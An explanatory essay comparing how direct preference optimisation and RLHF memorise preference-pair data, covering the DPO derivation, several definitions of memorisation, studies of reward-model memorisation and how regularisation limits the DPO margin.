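# Does direct preference optimisation memorise its preference data more than RLHF, and what does regularisation change?

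## Preference pairs, the training methods and the meanings of memorisation

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers fit a language model to human judgements about its answers. A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is first trained on a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not helpful. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a later variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model.

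A model can retain traces of its training data, and these can do harm when the data consists of preference comparisons. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out that the data used to train the scoring model usually contains a higher proportion of sensitive material than the data from any other training stage, because humans label it and large providers often gather it continuously from users' conversations with their products. The data also has commercial value because human labels are expensive to collect. Whether DPO memorises more of this data than RLHF does depends on what "memorise" means, and researchers use the word and related terms for at least five different things.

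### A pair, a score and a penalty

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" One response reads, "Ask him in writing for an itemised list of the deductions, and keep a copy of the letter." The other reads, "Landlords do that. There isn't much you can do." The labeller chooses the first. The record then holds three pieces of text and a binary label showing which response the labeller preferred. The prompt may contain private facts about the user, while the responses usually come from a model.

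Before using preference pairs, developers normally do supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers to the kinds of prompts it will receive. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model. The copy that developers keep training is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever produces the actions, and here it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

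To get from choices to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. The assumption is a convenience. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call it unreasonable for data that pools many raters, as any large collection must, and then adopt it for most of their analysis, like nearly everyone else.

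In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. They usually take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters so that the chosen response y_w outscores the rejected response y_l. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Then they train the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

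The left-hand term is the average reward of responses the policy generates, and the right-hand term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over those responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. A larger β (Pappu and colleagues write α) keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers. Generated text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They typically optimise it with reinforcement learning, most often proximal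 policy optimisation (PPO).

### The DPO loss and the margin

Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO as a way to reach the same objective without the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt x and define

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

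This is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. That policy is π\*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

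Computing π\* directly is hopeless, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Put the trainable policy in place of π\*, take the same logistic loss that a reward model would get, and the DPO loss on one pair is

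$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin h is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so h is 0 and each response has an implied probability of 0.5 of being preferred. As h grows, the loss falls. IPO keeps the same h but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that is smallest at a fixed, finite margin.

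Since h measures change from the reference model, it leaves out anything that model had already learned. No fine-tuned model was available for the dialogue task, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a base model on the chosen responses alone, then ran DPO on the pairs. The policy had therefore trained on the chosen responses before DPO began. If a policy trained this way recites a chosen response, it may have memorised that response during fine-tuning, and h can still be close to zero.

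The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes RLHF as an online method, in which the policy trains on responses it generates during training. It classes DPO and IPO as offline methods, in which the policy trains on a fixed collection of text.

### Where the two routes meet and where they part

RLHF and DPO share an objective, and under ideal conditions they reach the same policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists these conditions: unlimited preference data, labellers who choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, exact optimisation, a class of reward models that includes the true reward function, and a class of policies that includes the best policy. Any difference in what the two methods memorise must come from finite data, from models that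 cannot represent the true reward function or the best policy, or from how training runs in practice.

Finite data alone cannot explain a difference in memorisation between DPO and RLHF. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same optima, however few preference pairs there are, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact. When the objective includes a reference model, the proof also needs the policy class to contain the optimum. Under those assumptions, RLHF run to its optimum on a hundred pairs would reproduce whatever DPO's optimum had learned from the same pairs, including any accidental patterns, because the reward model would not filter them out.

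Real training breaks these assumptions in several ways. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a 6-billion-parameter reward model was used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, so the two could hardly express the same functions. They show that RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better, when only the policy class is too limited, and that the advantage reverses when only the reward class is too limited.

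They also construct an example in which finite data makes the two methods perform differently, with models of equal size. A model outputs two tokens, and the reward depends on only k of the first token's d features. From n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can achieve a squared error of order k log d / n. DPO's error is of order d/n or worse, at least for large n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is roughly 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The gap arises because a reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to give each token a probability that already accounts for everything that might follow it, which mixes a simple reward with the reference model's own probabilities.

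In a small experiment with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), Shi and colleagues trained DPO models and separate reward models on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, and the separate reward model's advantage over DPO grew as the number of pairs fell.

Both papers compare the quality of the resulting policies or rewards, and neither measures memorisation. Their results do make heavier memorisation under DPO plausible, because a model that needs more pairs to learn the general rule may still fit the pairs it has, and could do so by storing them. But the same theory allows cases where RLHF performs worse, and a poor estimate of the reward need not contain any text from the preference data.

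### Ranking a pair without being able to recite it

The landlord pair shows why the word "memorise" needs splitting up. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response, which is about 20 tokens long, a log-probability of −40, and the rejected response −30. DPO training moves them to −36 and −86. The margin is then

$$h=(-36+40)-(-86+30)=4+56=60$$

With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the policy's implied probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response is σ(6), or 99.75%. The policy ranks this pair almost perfectly, yet the chosen response still has a probability of only e⁻³⁶, about one in 4 quadrillion, and the rejected response has far less. Repeatedly sampling answers to the landlord question will not produce either response in practice. Taking the most likely token at every step would produce the chosen response only if each of its 20 tokens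 were the most likely in its position, and their typical probability is only about 17%.

A model can also memorise a response without memorising the comparison it came from. If developers fine-tune a model for many rounds on only the chosen response, it may reproduce that response word for word, even though its training data never included the rejected response or the labeller's judgement.

### Five things that go by the name

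Some of the vocabulary for memorisation comes from work on classifiers and some from work on text generators. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists label memorisation, counterfactual memorisation and exact memorisation as separate forms, each with its own literature. Researchers often treat successful membership inference or overfitting as evidence that a model has kept its training data, though neither is strictly a kind of memorisation.

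By memorisation, most people mean verbatim memorisation, in which the model reproduces a training response exactly or nearly when given its prompt. Testers give the model each prompt and measure the share of examples for which its output matches the training text, usually with an edit-distance threshold that admits near copies. One older definition counts an example as memorised if any prompt can extract it, but nobody can test every prompt. Pappu and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the model to produce the rest of an example when given its opening.

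A model's output can match its training data even when the model has not memorised it. Pappu and colleagues give the fragment `range(10`, which any competent code model will complete with a closing bracket whether or not the line was in its training data. A reproduction test can also miss memorised data. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, studied models that had memorised personal data such as email addresses but rarely produced it when asked. After further training on harmless facts with no personal data in them, the same models revealed more of it. Preference pairs add another difficulty, because DPO training makes the rejected response less likely relative to the chosen one. A policy may never produce a rejected response precisely because training on that response affected it strongly, and a reproduction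 test cannot detect this. More generally, Pappu and colleagues warn that judging the leakage of sensitive data requires knowing which data is sensitive, and nobody has a complete list for a large real collection.

Counterfactual memorisation deals with the closing-bracket problem by asking what the model would have done without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

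$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here S is a random subset of the data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is any measure of performance on x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly. To estimate the two averages, they trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, and compared the models trained on x with the rest. An unusual text entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-market notice that recurs throughout the data with only the company's details changed scored about 0.04.

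That low score is correct by the definition but unhelpful for some purposes. If fifty labellers saw nearly the same prompt and response, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy scores near zero even though the model may easily reproduce the shared text. Very hard examples also score low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. Hardly anyone can afford 400 training runs of a modern model, so Pappu and colleagues use a single control model trained on none of the data under test. They count an example as memorised if the trained model reproduces it and the control does not. This method removes the whole set rather than one example, so an example can count as memorised even when the model learned it mostly from similar examples in the set.

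Outsiders cannot retrain the model, but they can try membership inference, which means deciding from a finished model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. The tester collects examples that the developers used and examples that they did not, then calculates an attack score that measures how well the decisions separate the two groups. Membership inference is closely related to counterfactual memorisation, because if a model behaves identically with and without a pair in its training data, the attacker has nothing to detect. For preference data, the tester must specify whether the "example" is the prompt, one response, or the complete pair with the mark showing which response was preferred, since an attacker could be asking about any of these.

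A successful membership inference attack reveals whether an example was in the training data. It does not recover any text, and the attacker must already have the example, so a model can be highly vulnerable to the attack without ever reproducing a line of its training data. The answer can do damage by itself if the prompt came from a particular person's conversation, or if a company wants to know whether a rival trained on its labels. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better one may succeed.

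Label memorisation concerns the label of a preference pair, the single bit that records which response was preferred. Zhang and colleagues adapted their formula from Feldman's work on classifiers. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) informally defines a learning algorithm as having memorised an example's label if the trained model predicts that label and a model trained on the same data without the example probably would not. A preference label can reveal somebody's taste or politics even when both responses are public and harmless. Feldman argues that rare and atypical cases can make some memorisation of this kind necessary for near-optimal accuracy, so finding it is not in itself proof of bad training.

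Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide the closest measurement for preference pairs in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, though they studied reward models and not policies. They score each pair by the probability that a reward model gives to the labeller's choice when the pair was in its training data, minus the same probability when it was not. To estimate this, they trained a reward model with a backbone of about 1 billion parameters on 25 subsets of each of two datasets, with every pair present in 20 subsets and absent from 5. High scores were rare, and the model ranked most pairs correctly whether or not it had seen them.

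The difference is an imperfect measure of label memory. Verhoeven and colleagues note that it is the same for a pair the model always ranks correctly and for one it always ranks incorrectly, so they report the two halves separately. They also held out whole users at a time to stop one person's tastes from leaking across the split. This is sensible, but it means that the models trained without a given pair also lacked all other data from that user, so part of the score may reflect memory of the user rather than the pair. Consistent with this, the models in one dataset did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised this trait of the users. A stricter test would keep both responses in the training data and withhold or reverse only the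 preference label.

Overfitting is a property of the whole training run, in which the model fits its training pairs better than unseen pairs from the same source. It is usually measured as the gap in loss or ranking accuracy between the training set and a held-out set. For DPO, one can also compare the average margin h on the two sets. Zhang and colleagues deliberately overfitted text models on a set of news articles. After 60 passes, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly on the training data and 31.1% on held-out data, and the held-out figure had begun to fall at around the fifth pass.

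Problems can start sooner with preference data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its model of the same name, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass over the same pairs, and attributes this to high memorisation. Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages, first with a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones.

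The gap takes little compute to measure, but it is reliable only if the held-out set is properly separated from the training data. If the same users appear in both, a model that has learnt their individual tastes will also do well on the held-out pairs, and the gap will be smaller than it should be. The gap can also hide a few extreme cases because it is an average. When performance is measured by ranking accuracy, the mean counterfactual score over all pairs equals, in expectation, the gap between training and held-out accuracy. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, fifty that a model ranks correctly only because it trained on them widen the gap by at most 0.05 of a percentage point.

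## What passes from the pairs through a reward model into the policy

In RLHF, the text of a preference pair goes into the reward model, and only scores come out. When the reward model trains on the landlord pair, it receives the question with each of the two answers and outputs a score for each. The loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. That strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.02 when Δ is 4. Any word in either answer can affect the update, so the reward model can store the text.

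The policy gets much less. Reinforcement learning uses only the prompts, as Pappu and colleagues point out, and discards the responses that came with them. The policy receives the landlord question and generates an answer of its own, perhaps "Write to him and ask what the money was for." The reward model returns a score for that answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the average update to the policy is

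$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-b\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where b is a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. PPO adds limits on the size of each step but works with the same ingredients. Every y in the formula is a response that the policy itself generated. The labeller's two responses appear nowhere, and they can influence the policy only through the number r, which Pappu and colleagues call a "low information signal".

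Suppose the reward model had memorised the chosen landlord answer and scored that exact wording 4 points above anything else. The reference model gives this answer a log-probability of −40, so the chance that a billion sampled answers would include it is about 4 in a billion, and the policy would almost certainly never be rewarded for it.

The objective itself does not provide this protection. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy π\* multiplies the answer's probability of e⁻⁴⁰ by e⁴⁰, and the two factors cancel exactly. If every other answer scored zero, the best policy would recite the memorised answer half the time. Real training keeps the text out because it works by sampling and never comes near this optimum. Swamy and colleagues' proof that RLHF and DPO share their optima therefore has little bearing on recitation in actual runs.

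Real reward models are smoother than this example, so an answer that shares half its wording with a memorised one may earn part of the bonus, and the policy could then approach the memorised text in steps. This is most likely when the policy already generates something similar, as it will if developers collected the pairs by sampling from an earlier version of the same model. In that case, though, a model wrote the responses, so reciting them reveals little. Memorisation is more worrying when a person wrote the text and it contains a name or a file path, but the policy has almost no chance of producing such text unaided.

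In a test close to that case, Pappu and colleagues trained a reward model on code examples in which invented file paths, such as one through a folder named after a Megan Collins, carried the positive label. They then trained a policy against it with a weak KL penalty and found no demonstrable memorisation. In their main experiment, the policy reproduced under 1% of the complete code examples used to train the reward model. They also cite an attack on RLHF by Rando and Tramèr, which has to poison a relatively large part of the reward model's data before it changes the policy.

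The reward model limits only the information that has to pass through it to reach the policy. The prompts reach the policy directly, and so do the chosen responses if developers also use them for supervised fine-tuning.

### What reward models store

A reward model can fit its training data without memorising individual examples. Pappu and colleagues checked that their reward models clearly separated the positive from the negative examples they had trained on, whereas a reward model trained on other code scored the two groups nearly the same. But the file paths in the positive examples came from a list of only 100, each used about 15 times, so a reward model could separate the groups just by learning what such paths look like.

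The experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues gives better evidence because it compares reward models trained on a pair with reward models that were not. Each pair was missing from 5 of the 25 training subsets. A pair's memorisation score is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for the labeller's choice.

The datasets differ in ways that matter for the results. PRISM contains about 57,900 pairs from roughly 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated each response from 1 to 100. The responses to their opening prompts came from a pool of 21 language models. The English-language subset of COMMUNITY that Verhoeven and colleagues used contains about 137,000 pairs from some 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses, all from the same model.

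Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model from Llama-3.2-1B for one pass on the chosen responses, then deliberately overtrained it for three passes with the Bradley–Terry loss. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after the first of these passes, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end of the third. The training loss dropped sharply after every pass. When they extended five PRISM runs to ten passes, the loss kept dropping this way, which they take as a sign that the models had memorised all their training pairs.

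To find out which pairs the models memorised most, they labelled every response with 84 features, such as length, emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' records about users and source models, then trained a small network to predict each pair's memorisation score. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each feature contributed. The network explained 39% of the variation in the score on PRISM and about a third on COMMUNITY. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since each held-out average comes from only five models.

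Pairs on which users felt strongly had high memorisation scores. On PRISM, the reward model performed much better on pairs with a wide gap between the user's two ratings if those pairs were in its training set. If they were not, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory. A good reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and save memorisation for close calls. The Bradley–Terry loss does not encourage this, because a model can safely lower the loss by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly.

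Part of this result may come from the training recipe. The loss for the PRISM models included a term based on the gap between the user's ratings, and Verhoeven and colleagues quote Llama 2's developers as finding that such a term helps with clear-cut pairs and hurts with similar ones. The COMMUNITY models apparently had no such term and showed the same pattern, but the strength of preference in their data is only an estimate, based on how different users judged the same responses.

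On PRISM, the identity of the model behind each response made the largest average contribution to the memorisation score, at 0.45 against 0.25 for strength of preference. This ranking depends on the measure, because on its own model identity explained only 2% of the variation, and strength of preference 21%. The reward models never received the name of the source model, so they can only have recognised it by its style. They gave high scores to largely the same source models that users liked. They applied this general rule about style and memorised the exceptions. When a user chose a response from an unpopular model, the reward models did much worse than usual if they had not trained on that pair, but only moderately worse if they had.

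On unseen pairs, the reward models also favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They were less accurate on pairs in which the user preferred a one-word reply or a refusal, unless they had trained on those pairs.

Such rules are common in reward models. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model with 4 billion parameters on a different preference dataset. On a public benchmark, it ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly but only 41.3% of the hard ones, for which length and formatting are poor guides. Random guessing would get 50%. They then reduced the weight of any training pair whose score gap changed a lot when they rewrote the chosen response in a plainer style, and accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0%. Such a shortcut is a bad generalisation from many pairs, so it can do damage even if the model has memorised none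 of them individually.

The poor results on unseen pairs from COMMUNITY's second recruitment wave, which supplied 13% of the users, are harder to interpret. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topic, and they attribute the results to memory of a trait of the group. Their held-out results don't fit this explanation well. Each reward model trained on about four-fifths of the users, so its training normally included most of the second wave. A stored trait common to the wave should have helped with the remaining members, but performance on them dropped. Memory of individual users or individual pairs would explain the pattern better. Verhoeven and colleagues also report that memorisation scores vary more within users than between them, which suggests memory of pairs.

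A production reward model should memorise less than these did if its developers stop after one pass through the data, but it could memorise more if they use full fine-tuning. Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, here amounting to 2% of its parameters. The earlier studies they cite agree that such methods memorise less than full fine-tuning at the same level of performance. Verhoeven and colleagues also repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, using eight subsets that included each pair and two that did not. The memorisation scores correlated strongly with those of the smaller model and were slightly higher. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

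### Why biases get through when text does not

Sampling is far more likely to produce a given style than a given sentence. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are bulleted lists, and the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any list. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a list by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of lists to 65%. The policy produces lists from the first batch, so training picks up the bonus immediately. Adding the same 0.2 to the score of the landlord answer's exact wording would raise its probability from e⁻⁴⁰ to e⁻³⁸, which is still too low for the policy to produce it in practice.

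In one extreme case, a policy that Pappu and colleagues trained with a weak KL penalty ended up answering every prompt with `#`. They suspect this came from how they built the dataset. Many of the positive examples were lines picked at random from Python files, where 40–50% of the lines were comments, which begin with `#`. The reward model had probably learned to score comments highly. If so, an accident of the training data determined the policy's entire output, even though the policy recited none of that data.

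RLHF may therefore keep the text of the pairs out of the policy while still passing on peculiarities of the dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues did not train any policies, so the extent of this is uncertain. What a reward model memorises about one unusual pair should mostly not reach the policy, for the same reason that the text does not. A general tendency to score long answers or the style of certain models highly is much more likely to reach it. None of this shows that DPO avoids such biases. It learns from the same labels, and Verhoeven and colleagues leave the reward function implicit in a DPO policy to future work.

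### Whether a separate reward model regularises the policy

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the reward model also protects the policy from overfitting. Suppose that 80% of people would choose the first landlord answer. If only one person labels the pair, the recorded preference is either 100% or 0%, and even with three labellers there is a 51% chance that they all choose that answer. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a probability of 100% only if the gap between the scores is infinite, in which case the best policy never produces the rejected answer, however strong the KL penalty.

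Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, reward models stop well short of infinite scores and end up underfitted. This underfitting, they write, is "crucial in obtaining a final policy that is sufficiently regularised" towards the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection, and nothing in its loss limits the margin. They base the claim about underfitting on what they have observed in practice and on earlier RLHF work in which regularising the reward function proved important. Their experiments compare DPO with IPO and do not include RLHF.

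A reward model minimises the same logistic loss as DPO on the same labels. That loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6, so a reward model can go on widening the gap for as long as training lasts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say in their introduction that both RLHF and DPO can overfit in principle. Reward models do overfit in experiments. Verhoeven and colleagues' models became less accurate on unseen pairs after the first pass through the data, and Cohere's reward models collapsed on their second. Regularising the scores does not help if it leaves the gap free to grow. Verhoeven and colleagues included a term that pulls the two scores in a pair towards a sum of zero, but scores of +10 and −10 satisfy it with a gap of 20.

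A finite score gap does not guarantee a cautious policy either. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 2 changes the best policy's relative odds of the two answers by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A DPO policy with the same loss on that pair has a margin of 20, so it changes the odds by the same factor. Any protection that underfitting provides must therefore come from stopping early or limiting the scores. Developers can also stop DPO early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge.

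That conclusion may still be right for a different reason. An overfitted reward model exaggerates the score gaps between responses in its training pairs, but the policy learns from scores on its own responses. Where the two sets of text differ, the exaggerated gaps don't affect the policy's updates. DPO lacks this protection because it fits the labels by directly changing the probabilities of the training responses. On this view, the RLHF policy is protected because it trains on its own samples, and it would keep much of that protection even if the reward model had overfitted badly. Sampling would not protect it from the errors that an overfitted reward model makes on new text, since those errors affect the scores the policy learns from.

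Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods statistically, in a simplified setting where rewards are linear in a set of features and policies are log-linear. They bound how far the trained policy's true average reward falls short of the best possible. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors, the data's coverage of the features and a term that comes from the KL penalty itself, the shortfalls are

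$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

where n is the number of pairs, and d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy. If both have d features, the two expressions are equal at n = d/β², which for β = 0.1 means 100 pairs per feature. With ten pairs per feature, RLHF's shortfall is about 0.32 and DPO's is 1. With 1,000 pairs per feature, the figures are about 0.03 and 0.01. RLHF does better when data is scarce, then, and DPO when it is plentiful. Setting β to about √(d_P/n) gives DPO a shortfall of √(d_P/n), the same form as RLHF's, and the comparison then turns on which model has fewer features.

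Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have fewer preference pairs than dimensions, and in that case their bounds favour RLHF. But they also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1. With fewer pairs than dimensions, both bounds exceed 1 (again ignoring constants), so we can learn little about language models by comparing them.

The theory of Nika and colleagues cannot settle whether the reward model regularises the policy, because it rules out infinite scores by capping the size of the reward model's weights at a constant F. Their bound for RLHF contains the factor 2 + e⁻²ᶠ + e²ᶠ, which is about 10 when F is 1 and about 405 when F is 3, so the guarantee weakens quickly as F grows. If the reward model is too simple, so that the closest linear reward function differs from the true one by up to ε, the bound grows by 2ε, and more data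 does not remove this term. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering β as the data grows, provided that its policy class is rich enough. An underfitted reward model may therefore keep the policy close to the reference model partly because it fails to capture real preferences, and not only because it doesn't fit noise in the labels.

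## What the DPO loss does to a single pair

In DPO, no sampling step keeps the text of the pairs away from the policy. Each update uses the probabilities of the two recorded responses, token by token. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

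Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets makes the chosen response more likely and the second makes the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−βh) is the policy's implied probability that a labeller would prefer the rejected response. Updates are therefore strong when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and weak when it ranks the pair well. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With β = 0.1, the weight changes with the margin as follows.

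| Margin h | Implied probability of the labeller's choice | Weight σ(−βh) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The weight never reaches zero, so each further pass over the pair widens the margin slightly, unless updates from other pairs counteract this.

The term that raises the chosen response's probability is the same gradient that supervised fine-tuning would use on that response. DPO can therefore store text as fine-tuning does, and RLHF has no equivalent. Fine-tuning keeps pushing until every token of the response has a probability close to 1, but DPO's push depends only on the margin. At h = 50 that push has dropped to about 1/75 of its starting strength, whether the policy gives the chosen response a probability of one half or one in a quadrillion.

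If the two responses begin with the same words, DPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of those words. The policy predicts the same tokens from the same context in both responses, so the gradients cancel. Suppose both landlord answers opened by repeating the tenant's name and address. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer would train the policy to produce that opening, but DPO would not.

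### A single label has no finite best margin

Suppose again that 80% of people would choose the first landlord answer, but that the data contains many of their judgements. Eight in ten of these push the margin up with strength σ(−βh), and two in ten push it down with strength σ(βh). The pushes balance when

$$0.8\,\sigma(-\beta h)=0.2\,\sigma(\beta h)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta h=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39$$

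The best margin is about 13.9 with β = 0.1 and 2.8 with β = 0.5, so a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

If the data contains only one judgement of the pair, no opposing judgement penalises a larger margin, so no finite margin minimises the loss, whatever the value of β. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general rule that the best value of βh is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the chosen response. This value is infinite when the preference is certain, as it always appears to be when a pair is labelled only once.

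This argument is the basis of the case against DPO in the paper that proposed IPO, whose loss has a finite target. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) summarises the problem as a KL penalty that weakens as preferences become more deterministic. A policy could overfit to the preference label in this way without having stored any of the chosen response's text.

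### What limits the margin in practice

No training run reaches an infinite margin. The shrinking weight slows the growth, and Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, provide equations that show by how much. They analyse a simplified model in which each response is a single token and only the final layer of the network changes. For one pair on its own, their equations imply that the training time needed to reach a margin h is proportional to

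$$\beta h+e^{\beta h}-1$$

With β = 0.1, reaching a margin of 100 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 50. Developers usually fine-tune with low learning rates for only a few epochs (passes through the data), so a typical run ends long before the difference between a very large margin and an infinite one matters.

The pairs also share parameters, so each one affects the margins of the others. In Im and Li's simplified model, the margin of pair j changes at a rate proportional to

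$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-\beta h_i)\,a_{ij}\,\langle g(x_i),g(x_j)\rangle$$

where N is the number of pairs and g(x) is the vector the network computes from prompt x. The factor a is 2 if two pairs have the same chosen and rejected responses, −2 if the labels are reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no response in common. Pairs with similar prompts and the same preference therefore raise each other's margins, and contradictory pairs hold each other back.

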